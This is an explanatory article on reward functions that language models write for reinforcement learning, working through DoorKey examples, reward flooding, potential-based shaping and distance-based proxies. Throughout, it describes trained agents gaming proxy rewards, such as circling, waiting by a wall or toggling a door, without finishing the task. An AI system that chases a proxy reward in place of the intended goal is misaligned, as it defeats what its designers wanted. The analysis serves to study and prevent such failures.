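# Misleading proxy rewards in reward functions written by language models

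## How a language model writes a reward function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game, a simulated robot or a grid of squares, and receives a number after each step. Training changes the agent to increase the total of these numbers. The reward function, which somebody has to write, is the rule that produces each number.

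Since 2023, some researchers have used large language models to write reward functions. A researcher describes the task in English and lists the variables that the environment exposes, and the model returns a short Python program. This is attractive because people find rewards hard to design by hand. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of the reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners polled said they designed rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal.

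An agent trained this way optimises whatever the code computes. The code may use a proxy reward, which stands in for the intended goal by rewarding something that usually accompanies success, such as standing near the goal. The agent may be able to collect this reward without reaching the goal. Most of the evidence on how proxies fail comes from simulated grid worlds and simulated robots, so claims about messier settings need care.

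### A key, a door and a goal

DoorKey is a small puzzle from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds. A wall divides a square room in two. The agent and a key start on one side, and a locked door in the wall leads to the goal square on the other. Farama, the foundation that maintains MiniGrid, describes the mission as “use the key to open the door and then get to the goal”.

The *state* is everything about the puzzle at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces, where the key is, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. An *action* is one of seven numbered moves: turn left (0), turn right (1), go forward (2), pick up (3), drop (4), toggle (5) and done (6). Drop and done have no use in this task. The agent sees only part of the state, a patch of 7×7 squares, with three numbers per square for the object, its colour and its condition. Its *policy* is the rule, in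 practice a neural network, that turns this view into a probability for each action. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

MiniGrid's own reward for DoorKey is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) when the agent reaches the goal, and zero at every other step. With a limit of 640 steps, an agent that finishes in 20 steps earns 0.97 and one that finishes in 200 earns 0.72.

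What the agent learns to maximise is the *return*, the sum of rewards over the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, and γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward's weight is multiplied by γ for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, the return from the starting square is about 0.80 for the 20-step solution (0.97 × 0.99¹⁹) and about 0.10 for the 200-step solution. Discounting therefore penalizes delay much more than MiniGrid's formula does by itself.

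DoorKey gives a *sparse reward*, which the agent receives only when it completes the task. To do that, an untrained policy, which is close to random, has to walk up to the key, face it, pick it up, carry it to the door, face the door, toggle it, walk through and find the goal. A policy that picks uniformly among seven actions has a 1 in 7²⁰ chance, or about 1 in 80 quadrillion, of producing one particular sequence of 20 actions. The chance of completing the task is far higher, because many sequences work and the agent has hundreds of steps to wander, but nearly every early episode still ends with a return of exactly zero.

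The agent learns nothing from those zeros because of how its learning rule works. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, lets the agent act for a while, then compares the return that followed each action with the return the agent's network predicted. It makes actions with higher returns than predicted more likely, in small steps so that one lucky batch cannot ruin the policy. If every return is zero, the predictions settle at zero too, and PPO does not favour any action over another. Farama describes DoorKey as difficult for classical reinforcement learning algorithms because of its sparse reward.

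The usual remedy is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward on top of the task's own, meant to guide the agent before it first succeeds. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example, which adds 0.2 when the agent picks up the key. An agent that picks up the key by chance then receives more reward than predicted, so it learns to pick up keys more often and is more often carrying one when it faces the door. But someone has to choose which events deserve a bonus and how large each should be, and the right choices differ from task to task. Researchers now give this work to language models.

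### From description to trained agent

The researcher first writes a prompt that describes the task in words and specifies the interface to the environment: the name of the function to write, its arguments, and the meaning of each variable. The task description is often vaguer than it looks. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes a user who asks a robot to open a cabinet without saying whether it should pull the handle or the edge of the door. Both methods open the cabinet, but pulling the edge is more likely to damage it.

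The language model answers with code, which is then checked automatically. Wang and colleagues run each new function on dummy inputs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that permits only a few basic operations. If the function crashes, the model receives the error message and gets up to three more tries. Xie and colleagues use a similar loop and report that it cut the rate of code errors from 10% to nearly zero. Ma and colleagues instead request 16 functions at once, and in every environment they tried, at least one function in the first batch ran.

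A valid function is then used in training. The training program calls it after every step and passes the resulting reward to PPO or a similar algorithm. The simplest procedure, *one-shot generation*, keeps the first valid function regardless of how training turns out. *Refinement* adds a loop in which the researcher trains an agent briefly (a *probe run*), sends the results back to the language model and has it rewrite the function.

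Ma and colleagues compare reward functions using the reward design problem, which Satinder Singh and colleagues defined in 2010. A world model M specifies the states, the actions and how actions change the state. A learning algorithm A takes a reward function R and returns a policy, A(R). A fitness function F scores policies on the real task, for instance by *success rate*, the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task. The aim is to find the R that gives the highest F(A(R)). This score doesn't include the reward the agent receives from R, so a reward function can give the agent a lot of reward and still rank last.

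Here is an example reward function for the 8×8 version of DoorKey, written for illustration in the style of a language model. The goal is at column 6, row 6.

```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    total = reward                            # MiniGrid's own reward
    x, y = info["agent_pos"]
    distance = abs(6 - x) + abs(6 - y)        # squares to the goal
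    total += 0.02 * (1 - distance / 10)       # proximity term
    has_key = info["carrying"] == "key"       # interface assumption
    if has_key and not state.get("paid"):
        total += 1                            # whole-number bonus
        state["paid"] = True
    return total, state
```

An agent at column 2, row 3 is seven squares from the goal and gets 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 for the step. One square closer, it gets 0.008. It gets an extra 1 on the first step on which it holds the key, and 0.97 plus a final 0.02 for reaching the goal at step 20. The code runs, and someone reading it quickly would probably approve it.

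The proximity term adds reward on every step of the episode, and it measures distance in squares through the dividing wall, ignoring the door. The next two sections cover these two problems in turn. The whole-number bonus is zero both for an agent facing the key and for one in the opposite corner, so it cannot help the agent find the key. The line that sets `has_key` relies on a guess that the `carrying` field contains exactly the word "key". If the environment writes "yellow key" instead, the comparison is always false and the agent never receives the bonus. Python raises no error, and the sandbox would not reject the function.

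### Text2Reward and Eureka

In 2023, Wenhao Yu and colleagues used a language model to set the parameters of reward components that engineers had defined by hand. Text2Reward and Eureka, which appeared later that year, let the model write the reward code without predefined components. Both used the same version of GPT-4 and compared its reward functions with ones written by human experts, but they differ in the input they give the model.

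Xie and colleagues give GPT-4 a summary of the environment, which an expert writes as Python classes (the robot, the objects, their positions) with types and comments. The prompt also contains the instruction and a list of helper functions, such as ones for computing distances between points or handling rotations. One variant adds a worked example, consisting of the most similar instruction and its reward function from a library of verified ones. The answer to the current task is removed from the library. People can then improve the reward without reading code, by watching a video of the trained agent and saying what is wrong with it. When asked for a reward that would make a simulated four-legged robot lie down, GPT-4 wrote code that didn't specify which way up the robot should be, and a person corrected this with one sentence of feedback.

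Xie and colleagues tested the method on 17 simulated manipulation tasks, such as picking up a cube or opening a drawer. On 13 of them, the agents matched or beat agents trained on the expert rewards in success rate and speed of learning. On 4 of the 17, they did better on one of those measures. These 4 are included in the 13, because the abstract's figure of 13 covers all "similar or better" results, so the figures don't show that the generated rewards matched the expert ones on every task. The comparison favoured the expert rewards, since Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for those rewards and didn't retune them for the generated ones.

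No expert reward existed for six locomotion behaviours, including a backflip by a one-legged robot. The researchers watched 100 attempts at each behaviour and judged success themselves, with success rates from 94% to 100%. The abstract reports rates "exceeding 94%", although one behaviour scored exactly 94%. The researchers also ran policies for picking up and stacking cubes on a real robot arm, whereas most work in this area stays in simulation.

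In Eureka, Ma and colleagues prompt the language model with the environment's raw source code instead of a summary. They remove any reward code and add about a sentence describing the task. They reason that language models have seen a great deal of ordinary code, and that the source shows which variables exist and what they mean. Using the source also means that an expert doesn't have to describe each new environment. Eureka then generates 16 candidate functions per round for five rounds, or 80 per run, with each round building on the best function so far. The researchers did five runs per environment.

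Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. According to the abstract, Eureka's rewards outperform the human ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because Eureka matched or exceeded the human reward on all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of the 20 from another, or 24 of 29 in total. The human rewards were still a strong baseline. The researchers who designed the tasks had written them, and Ma and colleagues used training settings tuned to make those rewards work. Memorisation is also unlikely to explain the results, because the benchmarks came out around or after the point where GPT-4's training data ended.

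These results showed that a language model can write a reward function as good as an expert's. They are weaker evidence of how often a single attempt goes wrong, especially for Eureka, whose score comes from the reward function selected after a long search. Neither method restricted the form of the code. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaping reward leaves the best policies unchanged. But as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out, the theorem does not cover general dense rewards (rewards that can arrive at any step), which both systems write.

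### The experiments of Wang and colleagues

Wang and colleagues posted the most detailed study of the failures in May 2026 and revised it that October. They examined bad reward functions to find out what was wrong with them, whereas Ma and colleagues searched widely for a good one. The study used 13 simulated tasks, nine from MiniGrid and four from MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls joints with continuous forces.

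| Task | What the agent has to do | Subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| LavaGap-S5 | Cross a room and avoid lava | 2 |
| DoorKey-5×5 | Key, door, goal | 3 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | The same in a larger room | 3 |
| UnlockPickup | Key, door, then pick up a box | 4 |
| KeyCorridor-S3R1 | Find the way through a corridor with a locked room | 3 |
| BlockedUnlockPickup | Move a ball out of the way, then key, door, box | 4 |
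| FourRooms | Find the goal across four rooms | 1 |
| MultiRoom-N6 | Pass through six rooms | 1 |
| ObstructedMaze-2Dlh | Find a hidden key and clear an obstruction | 4 |
| Reacher | Touch a target with a two-joint arm | 1 |
| FetchReach | Bring a seven-joint arm's gripper to a point | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward | 1 |
| Hopper | Hop forward on one leg without falling | 1 |

For the two arms, success means ending within 0.05 units of the target. HalfCheetah and Hopper have no target to reach, and their standard reward functions already give reward at every step, mostly for forward speed, so Wang and colleagues measured return for these tasks instead of success rate. They included the MuJoCo tasks to test where ideas from the grid worlds stop working.

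The reward function in all of these experiments has the same signature as the example above. Its two most important arguments are `info` and `state`. `info` is a dictionary of readable facts about the current step. In MiniGrid it contains the agent's position, what the agent is carrying, the number of steps taken and allowed, and a short text describing events such as a door opening. For the arms it contains positions and the distance to the target. The reward function therefore has more information than the agent, because it can read exact coordinates while the policy gets only its 7×7 view. `state` is a scratchpad that lasts for one episode, not the state of the environment. The code can use it to record that it has already given a bonus, so that it doesn't give the bonus twice.

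The prompt also includes advice to give one-time bonuses of 0.1 to 0.3 for subgoals and to keep them small relative to the goal reward of about 1. The example function follows neither part of this advice. Wang and colleagues' model had the advice from its first attempt, so a lack of it cannot explain why the model's functions fail.

The language model was mostly Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. A smaller model may well make mistakes that a larger one avoids. The researchers added two stronger models, Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for one set of comparisons on DoorKey-8×8 and KeyCorridor. Every agent trained with PPO at γ = 0.99. Training lasted 3,000 episodes for the MiniGrid tasks and FetchReach, and 1,000 for the other three MuJoCo tasks. The reported figures are averages over the last 100 episodes of training.

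Wang and colleagues compared five conditions on each task. The first agent had only the environment's reward. The second had a reward function that the language model wrote in one attempt, and the third had one that the model refined up to three times, after probe runs of 500 episodes in MiniGrid or 200 in MuJoCo. The fourth had a reward function written by a human designer. The fifth used random network distillation, a general-purpose method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it has not seen before and needs no knowledge of the task.

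Most of the main results rest on ten training runs, each with a different random seed. Many of the side experiments have only three to five. Each run also used its own generated reward function, so a difference between runs could come from the code or from chance in training. To separate the two, the researchers took four of the tasks and ran training with every combination of five generated functions and five seeds, 25 runs per task.

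## How small rewards at every step can outweigh finishing the task

In DoorKey, the episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so it can earn no further reward. The agent loses nothing by finishing if only success earns reward. But if it also receives a shaping reward at every step, finishing means giving up all the later ones. A unit of shaping reward counts as much toward the return as a unit of reward for the task.

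Take a function that adds 0.02 for every forward action in DoorKey-8×8. There is a sensible idea behind it, since an untrained agent spends much of its time turning on the spot, and one that moves forward more often will see more of the room. The amount also looks harmless next to the reward for success. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) confirms the limit of 640 steps for this room. (The limit is ten times the number of squares in the grid, which also fits the 360 steps that *StructRL* (2026) lists for the 6×6 version. Larger rooms therefore leave more time for collecting small rewards.)

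Now compare two agents at γ = 0.99, ignoring turns for the moment. One walks forward without end and never solves the puzzle. Its return is

0.02 + 0.02γ + 0.02γ² + … = 0.02 / (1 − γ) = 2.0

The 640-step limit barely changes this, because a reward 640 steps away has a weight of only 0.0016. The other agent reaches the goal in 30 forward steps and collects 0.02 × (1 − γ³⁰) / (1 − γ) = 0.52 on the way. Its success reward is 1 − 0.9 × 30/640 = 0.958, which γ²⁹ reduces to 0.72, so its return is 1.24. The agent that ignores the task has a higher return, so a training algorithm that works perfectly will produce that agent.

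Wang and colleagues call this fault *reward flooding*. Small repeated shaping rewards add up to more than the reward for completing the task.

How small would the reward have to be? Let c be the reward per step, R the success reward and n the number of steps to the goal. Seen from the start, finishing at step n adds γⁿ⁻¹R, and carrying on instead adds cγⁿ/(1 − γ). Carrying on wins when

c > R(1 − γ)/γ

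With R = 0.958 and γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.0097, or about a hundredth of the success reward.

| Reward per forward step | Return for never finishing | Return for finishing in 30 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.02 | 2.00 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 5.00 | 2.02 |

The number of steps n cancels out of the inequality except for its small effect on R, so a shorter route to the goal doesn't fix the problem. Even an agent right in front of the goal gets about 0.98 for stepping onto it but close to 2.0 for walking away.

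Discounting limits the damage here. Without it, 640 forward steps would earn 12.8, against 1.56 for the 30-step solution. A lower discount factor γ would limit the damage further, but it would also leave the agent with very little incentive to seek a distant success. At γ = 0.9, the endless walk is worth only 0.2, less than finishing, but a success 30 steps away is worth less than 0.05 at the start.

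The proximity term in the example function from the previous section has the same fault. An agent that stands still one square from the goal gets 0.018 per step, for a total of about 1.8, while stepping onto the goal earns it about 0.99.

### Walking in circles

No room is long enough for an agent to walk forward 640 times in a row, so the agent also has to turn, and turns earn nothing under this reward function. If a share f of the agent's actions are forward moves, the endless walk is worth about 2f. The tightest circle, around a two-by-two block of squares, alternates moves and turns, so it is worth about 1.0. A lap around the edge of a four-by-six room takes 16 moves and 4 turns, so repeating it is worth about 1.6.

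Solving the puzzle also requires turning, picking up the key and toggling the door. If the agent spreads ten of these actions through the 30 forward moves, the return for solving drops from 1.24 to about 1.13. So the tight circle earns less than solving the puzzle, and the long lap earns more. Circling breaks even with solving when about 57% of the agent's actions are forward moves, and the agent already exceeds that by circling a two-by-three block of squares.

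The exact code also matters. If the function only checks whether the action number is 2 (forward), an agent can face a wall and choose that action at every step. In MiniGrid, the agent stays in place but still collects the full 2.0.

Wang and colleagues found that one of the reward functions the language model wrote for DoorKey-8×8 gave the agent 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned it a lot of reward, and solved the puzzle in about 5% of episodes. That was barely better than the 2.3% for agents with no shaping reward, while agents with one-shot reward functions averaged 58.3%. This is one function in one small grid world, but the result isn't surprising, because small rewards at every step can add up to more than the reward for finishing.

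The way PPO learns makes it hard for an agent to get out of this habit. Suppose the agent already walks laps worth 1.6, and its network has learned to predict that return. If it then wanders onto the goal, it gets 0.98, which is less than the network predicted, so PPO makes the last action less likely. Accidental successes therefore teach the agent to avoid the goal. MiniGrid's success reward also shrinks as the episode goes on, so walking on earns more than stepping onto the goal until about the last six steps. The agent can't tell when those steps begin, because its 7×7 view doesn't include the step count.

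Keeping the step reward below the threshold makes finishing the best policy, but PPO may not find that policy in 3,000 episodes. At 0.005 per step, for example, the agent collects step rewards from the first episode but rarely succeeds, so it may settle into walking before it has ever opened the door.

Another function in the same study was a milder case. It gave one-time bonuses of 0.2 for picking up the key and 0.25 for opening the door, plus 0.01 per step for holding the key. Holding the key forever is worth about 1.0 from the moment of pick-up, so the holding bonus is almost exactly at the threshold, and an agent with the key had little to gain by finishing. The function also subtracted 0.02 per step once 80% of the allowed steps had passed, perhaps to hurry the agent. But step 512 has a weight of 0.006 at the start of the episode, so this penalty did almost nothing to offset the bonus.

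In a probe run, the agent trained on this function succeeded in 29% of episodes. The language model then rewrote the function, removing the holding bonus and adding a bonus for getting further to the right than before. The improvement that followed therefore can't be credited to the removal alone.

### Shaping rewards that cancel out

There is a way to give guidance at every step without any risk of flooding, at least in theory. It is the result from 1999 by Ng, Harada and Russell that the previous section mentioned. The designer chooses a *potential function* Φ(s), which gives each state a score, and the agent gets the change in score as it moves from state s to state s′:

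F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is *potential-based shaping*. The task reward stays as it was, and F comes on top.

Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, explain why it works by adding up F over an episode that visits the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. With discounting, the sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. So does γ²Φ(s₂), and so on down the line. Everything in the middle cancels, and what remains is

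G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

where G is the return from the task reward and G′ the return with shaping. If the episode goes on forever, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, then the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. The only difference left is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent starts and not on anything it does. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policies stay the best.

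Jenner and colleagues compare Φ with potential energy in physics, where the energy a journey takes depends on its start and end, not its route. This property removes the incentive to walk in circles. An agent that takes a 20-step lap and returns to a square with potential 0.5 gets (γ²⁰ − 1) × 0.5 = −0.09.

Unlike the holding bonus, potential-based shaping rewards the agent for picking up the key but not for keeping it. Let the potential Φ be 0.2 while the agent has the key and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.99, picking up the key gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.198, and each later step with the key gives 0.99 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.002. If the agent holds the key forever, the discounted penalties add up to 0.198 and exactly cancel the initial reward. The agent still gets a clear signal at the moment of pick-up, when the signal is useful.

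Some potentials are sound even though they look like flooding at first. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal, an agent standing still five squares away gets 0.99 × (−5) + 5 = 0.05 per step. Over an endless episode, this comes to a discounted total of 5, but an agent that walks to the goal also gets 5 from the shaping, plus the task reward.

According to the theorem, adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the rules of the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that no other additive shaping reward does this in every environment. Jenner and colleagues showed that the converse still holds if the designer already knows that certain moves are impossible, as long as the agent's actions can determine which of the remaining states comes next. A bonus of another form may still do no damage in DoorKey, but this isn't guaranteed, so somebody has to check.

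The cancellation also holds when Φ uses coordinates that the policy never sees.

### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

Because real training episodes end, the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) doesn't vanish, and it can differ between policies. The fix is to give every state that ends an episode a potential of zero, a condition that Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, credit to a 2017 paper by Grześ.

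Potential-based shaping can favour the wrong behaviour if terminal states have nonzero potential. Suppose a goal worth 1 is behind a long wall, 100 steps away on foot, and a pit on the near side of the wall ends the episode after 5 steps with no reward. The designer bases the potential Φ on straight-line distance to the goal, so the goal gets 1 and the pit, just across the wall, gets 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.99, and leaving out −Φ(s₀), which is the same for both, walking to the goal returns 0.99⁹⁹ + 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.74. Jumping into the pit returns 0.99⁵ × 0.9 = 0.86, so the shaped reward favours the pit. If both endings have zero potential, the goal returns 0.37 and the pit returns 0, as in the original task.

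In practice this means that the agent pays back whatever potential it has built up when the episode ends. That can be awkward for a learner. If the square before the goal has a potential of 2 and the goal reward is 1, the final step gives 1 − 2 = −1. The best policy hasn't changed, because the agent received those 2 units earlier, but the step that completes the task now looks like a mistake if taken alone. Müller and Kudenko avoid this by capping the potential at 0.9 when the goal reward is 1, so that the last step always earns something. (Their potential comes from a model trained on a vision language model's judgements, an approach that belongs with later sections.)

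In DoorKey-8×8, the leftover at the time limit is tiny because γ⁶⁴⁰ is 0.0016. It matters more in short episodes, and it matters whenever an episode can end early in more than one way.

Müller and Kudenko argue that a poor potential only reduces the gain in learning speed and doesn't risk a worse policy. This is true of the optimal policy, which the theorem guarantees will stay the same. But the theorem doesn't limit how long the agent takes to learn that policy, so the claim is less obviously true for an agent with a fixed training budget. A bad potential could send the agent to the wrong part of the room for all 3,000 episodes.

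The functions in Wang and colleagues' study don't have this form. As they point out, their system doesn't enforce the discount correction (the deduction of 0.002 per step in the key example), and some of the functions penalize standing still. So none of the guarantees above apply to these functions.

### Bonuses that the agent gets only once

Most of those functions use a simpler protection. They give each bonus only once and record that in `state`. If a function instead gave 0.25 every time the door opened, an agent with the key could open and close it repeatedly, since the toggle action does both, and collect 0.25 on every second step. Discounted to the first opening, those bonuses total 0.25 / (1 − γ²), or about 12.6, more than ten times the success reward. With a flag in `state`, the agent gets 0.25 once and has no reason to touch the door again.

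Potential-based shaping solves the same problem without a flag. If Φ is 0.25 while the door is open and 0 otherwise, opening it gives 0.2475 and closing it one step later gives −0.25, which discounting by γ reduces to −0.2475, so the two cancel.

The agent keeps a one-time bonus, so the bonus can still change which path the agent prefers, as Wang and colleagues note. Suppose a room has two routes to the goal. The direct one takes 20 steps. The other takes 30 and passes a key that the agent doesn't need, but picking it up at step 10 earns a bonus of 0.2. Under MiniGrid's own reward, the direct route returns 0.80 and the detour 0.72. The bonus adds 0.2 × 0.99⁹ = 0.18 to the detour, which brings it to 0.90, so the agent will learn to take the detour.

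A one-time bonus is much less serious than flooding. The agent still finishes the task, because it gains nothing by staying once it has collected the bonus. A bonus of 0.2 also can't change which of two routes is better if their returns differ by more than 0.2, so small bonuses cause little distortion. In DoorKey, the agent has to fetch the key anyway, so a bonus for fetching it can hardly mislead the agent. Bonuses would be more misleading in a task with optional objects or several ways to reach the same end, where the language model has guessed at one of them.

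### How large one bonus should be

Even a bonus for the right event can be the wrong size. Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, discuss a robot that has to push an object to a target. They give this as an example of a reward that a language model might write:

r = −d + b if the robot is touching the object, and r = −d otherwise

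Here d is the distance from the object to the target and b is a whole-number bonus. Both parts make sense, because the robot has to touch the object and the object has to get closer to the target.

Turcato and colleagues tested the effect of b on a simpler version of the task, in which a point moves on a plane and its target is the origin. They treated the object as already attached to the point, so the agent got b at every step. They trained agents with soft actor-critic, another common learning algorithm, on ten random seeds with b = 10 and ten with b = 1. The agents with b = 1 learned markedly better. Their explanation is that with b = 10, the reward differs so little relative to its overall size between positions near the target and further away that the agent can barely tell them apart.

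For example, at γ = 0.99, an agent that stays on the target has a return of 100b, and one that stays half a unit away has a return of 100b − 50. With b = 10, these returns are 1,000 and 950, a difference of 5%. With b = 1, they are 100 and 50. The gap is 50 in both cases, but soft actor-critic predicts returns with a neural network, and an error of a few per cent hides the gap when b is 10 but hardly matters when b is 1.

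The experiment shows how a constant b affects learning. The constant added the same amount to every step, which can't change which policy is best when episodes have equal length, so the agents with b = 10 weren't exploiting the reward. The experiment also involved only a single point on a plane. In the full pushing task, b depends on touch and success ends the episode, so the per-step rewards would outweigh finishing the task. With b = 10, a robot that rested its gripper on the object half a unit from the target would get 9.5 per step for as long as it stayed there.

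Turcato and colleagues' answer to that problem is to make success enormous. Their system computes the success reward as

R = 10 × T × max(B, 1)

where T is the longest possible episode and B is the sum of the positive shaping rewards at that moment. With their limit of 1,000 steps, success is worth at least 10,000. Applied to the forward-step reward in DoorKey, the rule would give 6,400 for success. Even 30 steps away that is worth about 4,800, against 2.0 for walking forever.

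The proof that success outweighs all the shaping collected before it by a factor of ten assumes that each bonus is at least as large at the end as at any earlier step. This assumption can fail if, for example, a robot gets 10 per step for gripping an object and completes the task by letting go. If the grip bonus is gone at the moment of success, B drops to zero and R is 10T, which is no more than the robot could have collected by holding on.

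They compared functions with and without this structure on three simulated two-dimensional tasks, using ten functions of each kind per task and ten agents per function. Agents solved all three tasks consistently with the structure and much less consistently without it. This result is a little odd given their own argument about b = 10, because a success reward of 10,000 makes every shaping reward look flat by comparison. The structure probably works because the success reward doesn't affect the agent's predictions until the agent has succeeded at least once, and by then the shaping rewards have already guided it to success.

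### Rewards too small to matter

Making every shaping reward tiny would also prevent flooding, but it would bring back the problem that shaping was meant to solve. Wang and colleagues list *weak shaping* as a separate fault, in which the bonuses are too small relative to the task reward to guide learning, though they rarely saw it.

If the bonus for picking up the key were 0.001, it would probably have little effect on what the agent learns. In these experiments, PPO also rewards the policy for staying random, with a weight of 0.1, so that the agent keeps exploring. This term is about 0.19 for a policy that picks evenly among seven actions, while the key bonus would turn up only once in a few hundred steps. The size of the bonus's effect would depend on the implementation, because many versions of PPO rescale their learning signal, which makes a small reward count for more when there is nothing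 else to learn from.

Rewards that repeat at every step have a narrow range between too large and too small. In DoorKey, they outweigh finishing the task above roughly 0.01 per step, and at that size they add only 0.26 over a 30-step solution. A one-time bonus can be 20 or 30 times larger without giving the agent a reason to delay finishing, but its right size isn't obvious either. Wang and colleagues' first prompt recommends bonuses of 0.1, while their rewriting prompt warns that 0.1 may be too small and suggests rewarding progress in position instead.

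Weak shaping is also hard to recognise. If an agent gets almost no reward and never succeeds, its bonuses may be too small. But it may also have a large bonus for a key it never finds, or it may have had a bad training run. Wang and colleagues say they can't reliably tell weak shaping from a failure of the learning algorithm.

Their evidence is mixed on whether warning the language model about this problem helps. When they removed the automatic warning for weak shaping from the refinement loop, success fell from 93% to 64% on DoorKey-8×8, while it rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and one bad reward function can take a run from near 100% to near zero, so one unlucky run could account for most of either change.

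## Why being closer to a target is not the same as making progress

The proximity term in the first section's example function has a second fault. It measures distance in squares straight through the dividing wall, so an agent can get very close to the goal without making any progress on the puzzle.

Let N(s) be the number of actions a good policy still needs to finish the task from state s, and let d(s) be the measured distance between the agent and its target. The agent makes *progress* when N falls and gains *proximity* when d falls. A shaping reward should be based on N, but N is hard to compute, since anyone who knew it for every state could solve the task by always choosing an action that lowers it. Distance is a tempting substitute because it can be computed from just two sets of coordinates.

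In an empty room, an agent that gets closer to its goal is usually making progress. The simplest exception is a room with a wall, which may block the straight line to the goal. Distance and progress can also differ when the agent must first do something elsewhere. In DoorKey, an agent that starts beside the locked door has to fetch a key from the far corner, so each step it takes away from the door to get the key is progress.

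Distance also doesn't measure whether the agent can use the object it has reached. Suppose a robot's closed gripper is touching the side of a cube. The distance is close to zero, but the robot has to back off, open the gripper and lower it around the sides before it can lift the cube. Backing off increases the distance, so a robot rewarded for nearness does better in the short run by staying where it is.

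### Two squares away and twenty steps away

In one possible 8×8 DoorKey room, a wall fills column 5 except for a locked door in row 2 (row 1 is at the top). The goal is at column 6, row 6, and the key is at column 2, row 4. The agent starts at column 4, row 6, facing down, two squares from the goal but on the other side of the wall.

The shortest solution takes 20 actions:

| Actions | What the agent does | Distance to the goal afterwards |
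|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Turns, walks two squares left, turns, walks one up, picks up the key in front of it | 5 |
| 7–12 | Walks three squares up, turns, walks two right to the door | 6 (after a peak of 8) |
| 13–15 | Opens the door and walks two squares through it | 4 |
| 16–20 | Turns and walks four squares down to the goal | 0 |

Each of these actions lowers N by one, but only eight lower the distance. Six raise it, and the other six (the turns, the pick-up and the toggle) leave it unchanged.

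A reward function can use distance in several ways. The example function uses a *nearness* reward, which gives the agent 0.02 × (1 − d/10) after every step. A *signed-change* reward adds 0.1 for each square closer and subtracts 0.1 for each square further away. An *approach-only* reward adds 0.1 for each square closer but does not penalise moving away. The table shows the return for three behaviours at γ = 0.99. The returns include MiniGrid's own reward, which is worth 0.80 for the 20-step solution.

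| Shaping reward | Waiting by the wall | Stepping away and back forever | Key, door and goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearness | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| Signed change | 0 | −0.05 | 0.92 |
| Approach-only | 0 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

The nearness reward gives the agent 0.016 for each step it spends by the wall, and this accumulates like the forward-step reward in the previous section. The detour earns less than waiting because it takes the agent through squares with lower rewards and then ends the episode.

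The signed-change reward removes the incentive to wait. On the detour, the agent loses 0.1 six times and gains 0.1 eight times, for a total of 0.2, which matches its starting distance of two squares from the goal. Discounting reduces the total to 0.12 because the losses come first.

The approach-only reward looks like a kinder version of the same rule, since it doesn't punish the agent for exploring. But it rewards moving back and forth. The agent steps one square left, turns around, steps back and gets 0.1. Turning around takes two actions, so a full cycle takes six, and the first reward arrives at step 5:

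0.1 × γ⁴ / (1 − γ⁶) = 1.64

The agent can get even more reward by circling the edge of its half of the room. Each lap takes 16 moves and 4 turns, and 8 of the moves bring the agent closer to the goal. Repeating the lap forever is worth 3.78, more than twice as much as solving the puzzle.

In this room, a reward below about 0.026 per square would fix the problem, because solving the puzzle would then earn more than the lap. The designer could also reward the agent only when it gets closer to the goal than it has been before in the episode, so that repeating a cycle earns nothing, however large the reward is. But the agent starts two squares from the goal here and doesn't get closer than that until the last two actions of the solution. The reward would add 0.17 to the total for solving the puzzle and give the agent no guidance on the way to the key.

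### The bicycle that rode in circles

The classic example of such a cycle comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), which trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that can't yet balance will rarely reach a distant goal, so it makes sense to add a shaping reward for getting closer. According to *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021), the agent learned to ride in a circle and collect the shaping reward repeatedly. Unless a circle is centred on the goal, riding around it brings the bicycle closer to the goal for part of every lap, so the agent can keep earning reward if there is no penalty for moving away.

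*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traces some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that aren't potential-based, and gives methods for building potentials from distances. If the potential is the negative of the distance to the goal, as in the previous section, an agent gets the same total shaping reward whether it waits forever or reaches the goal.

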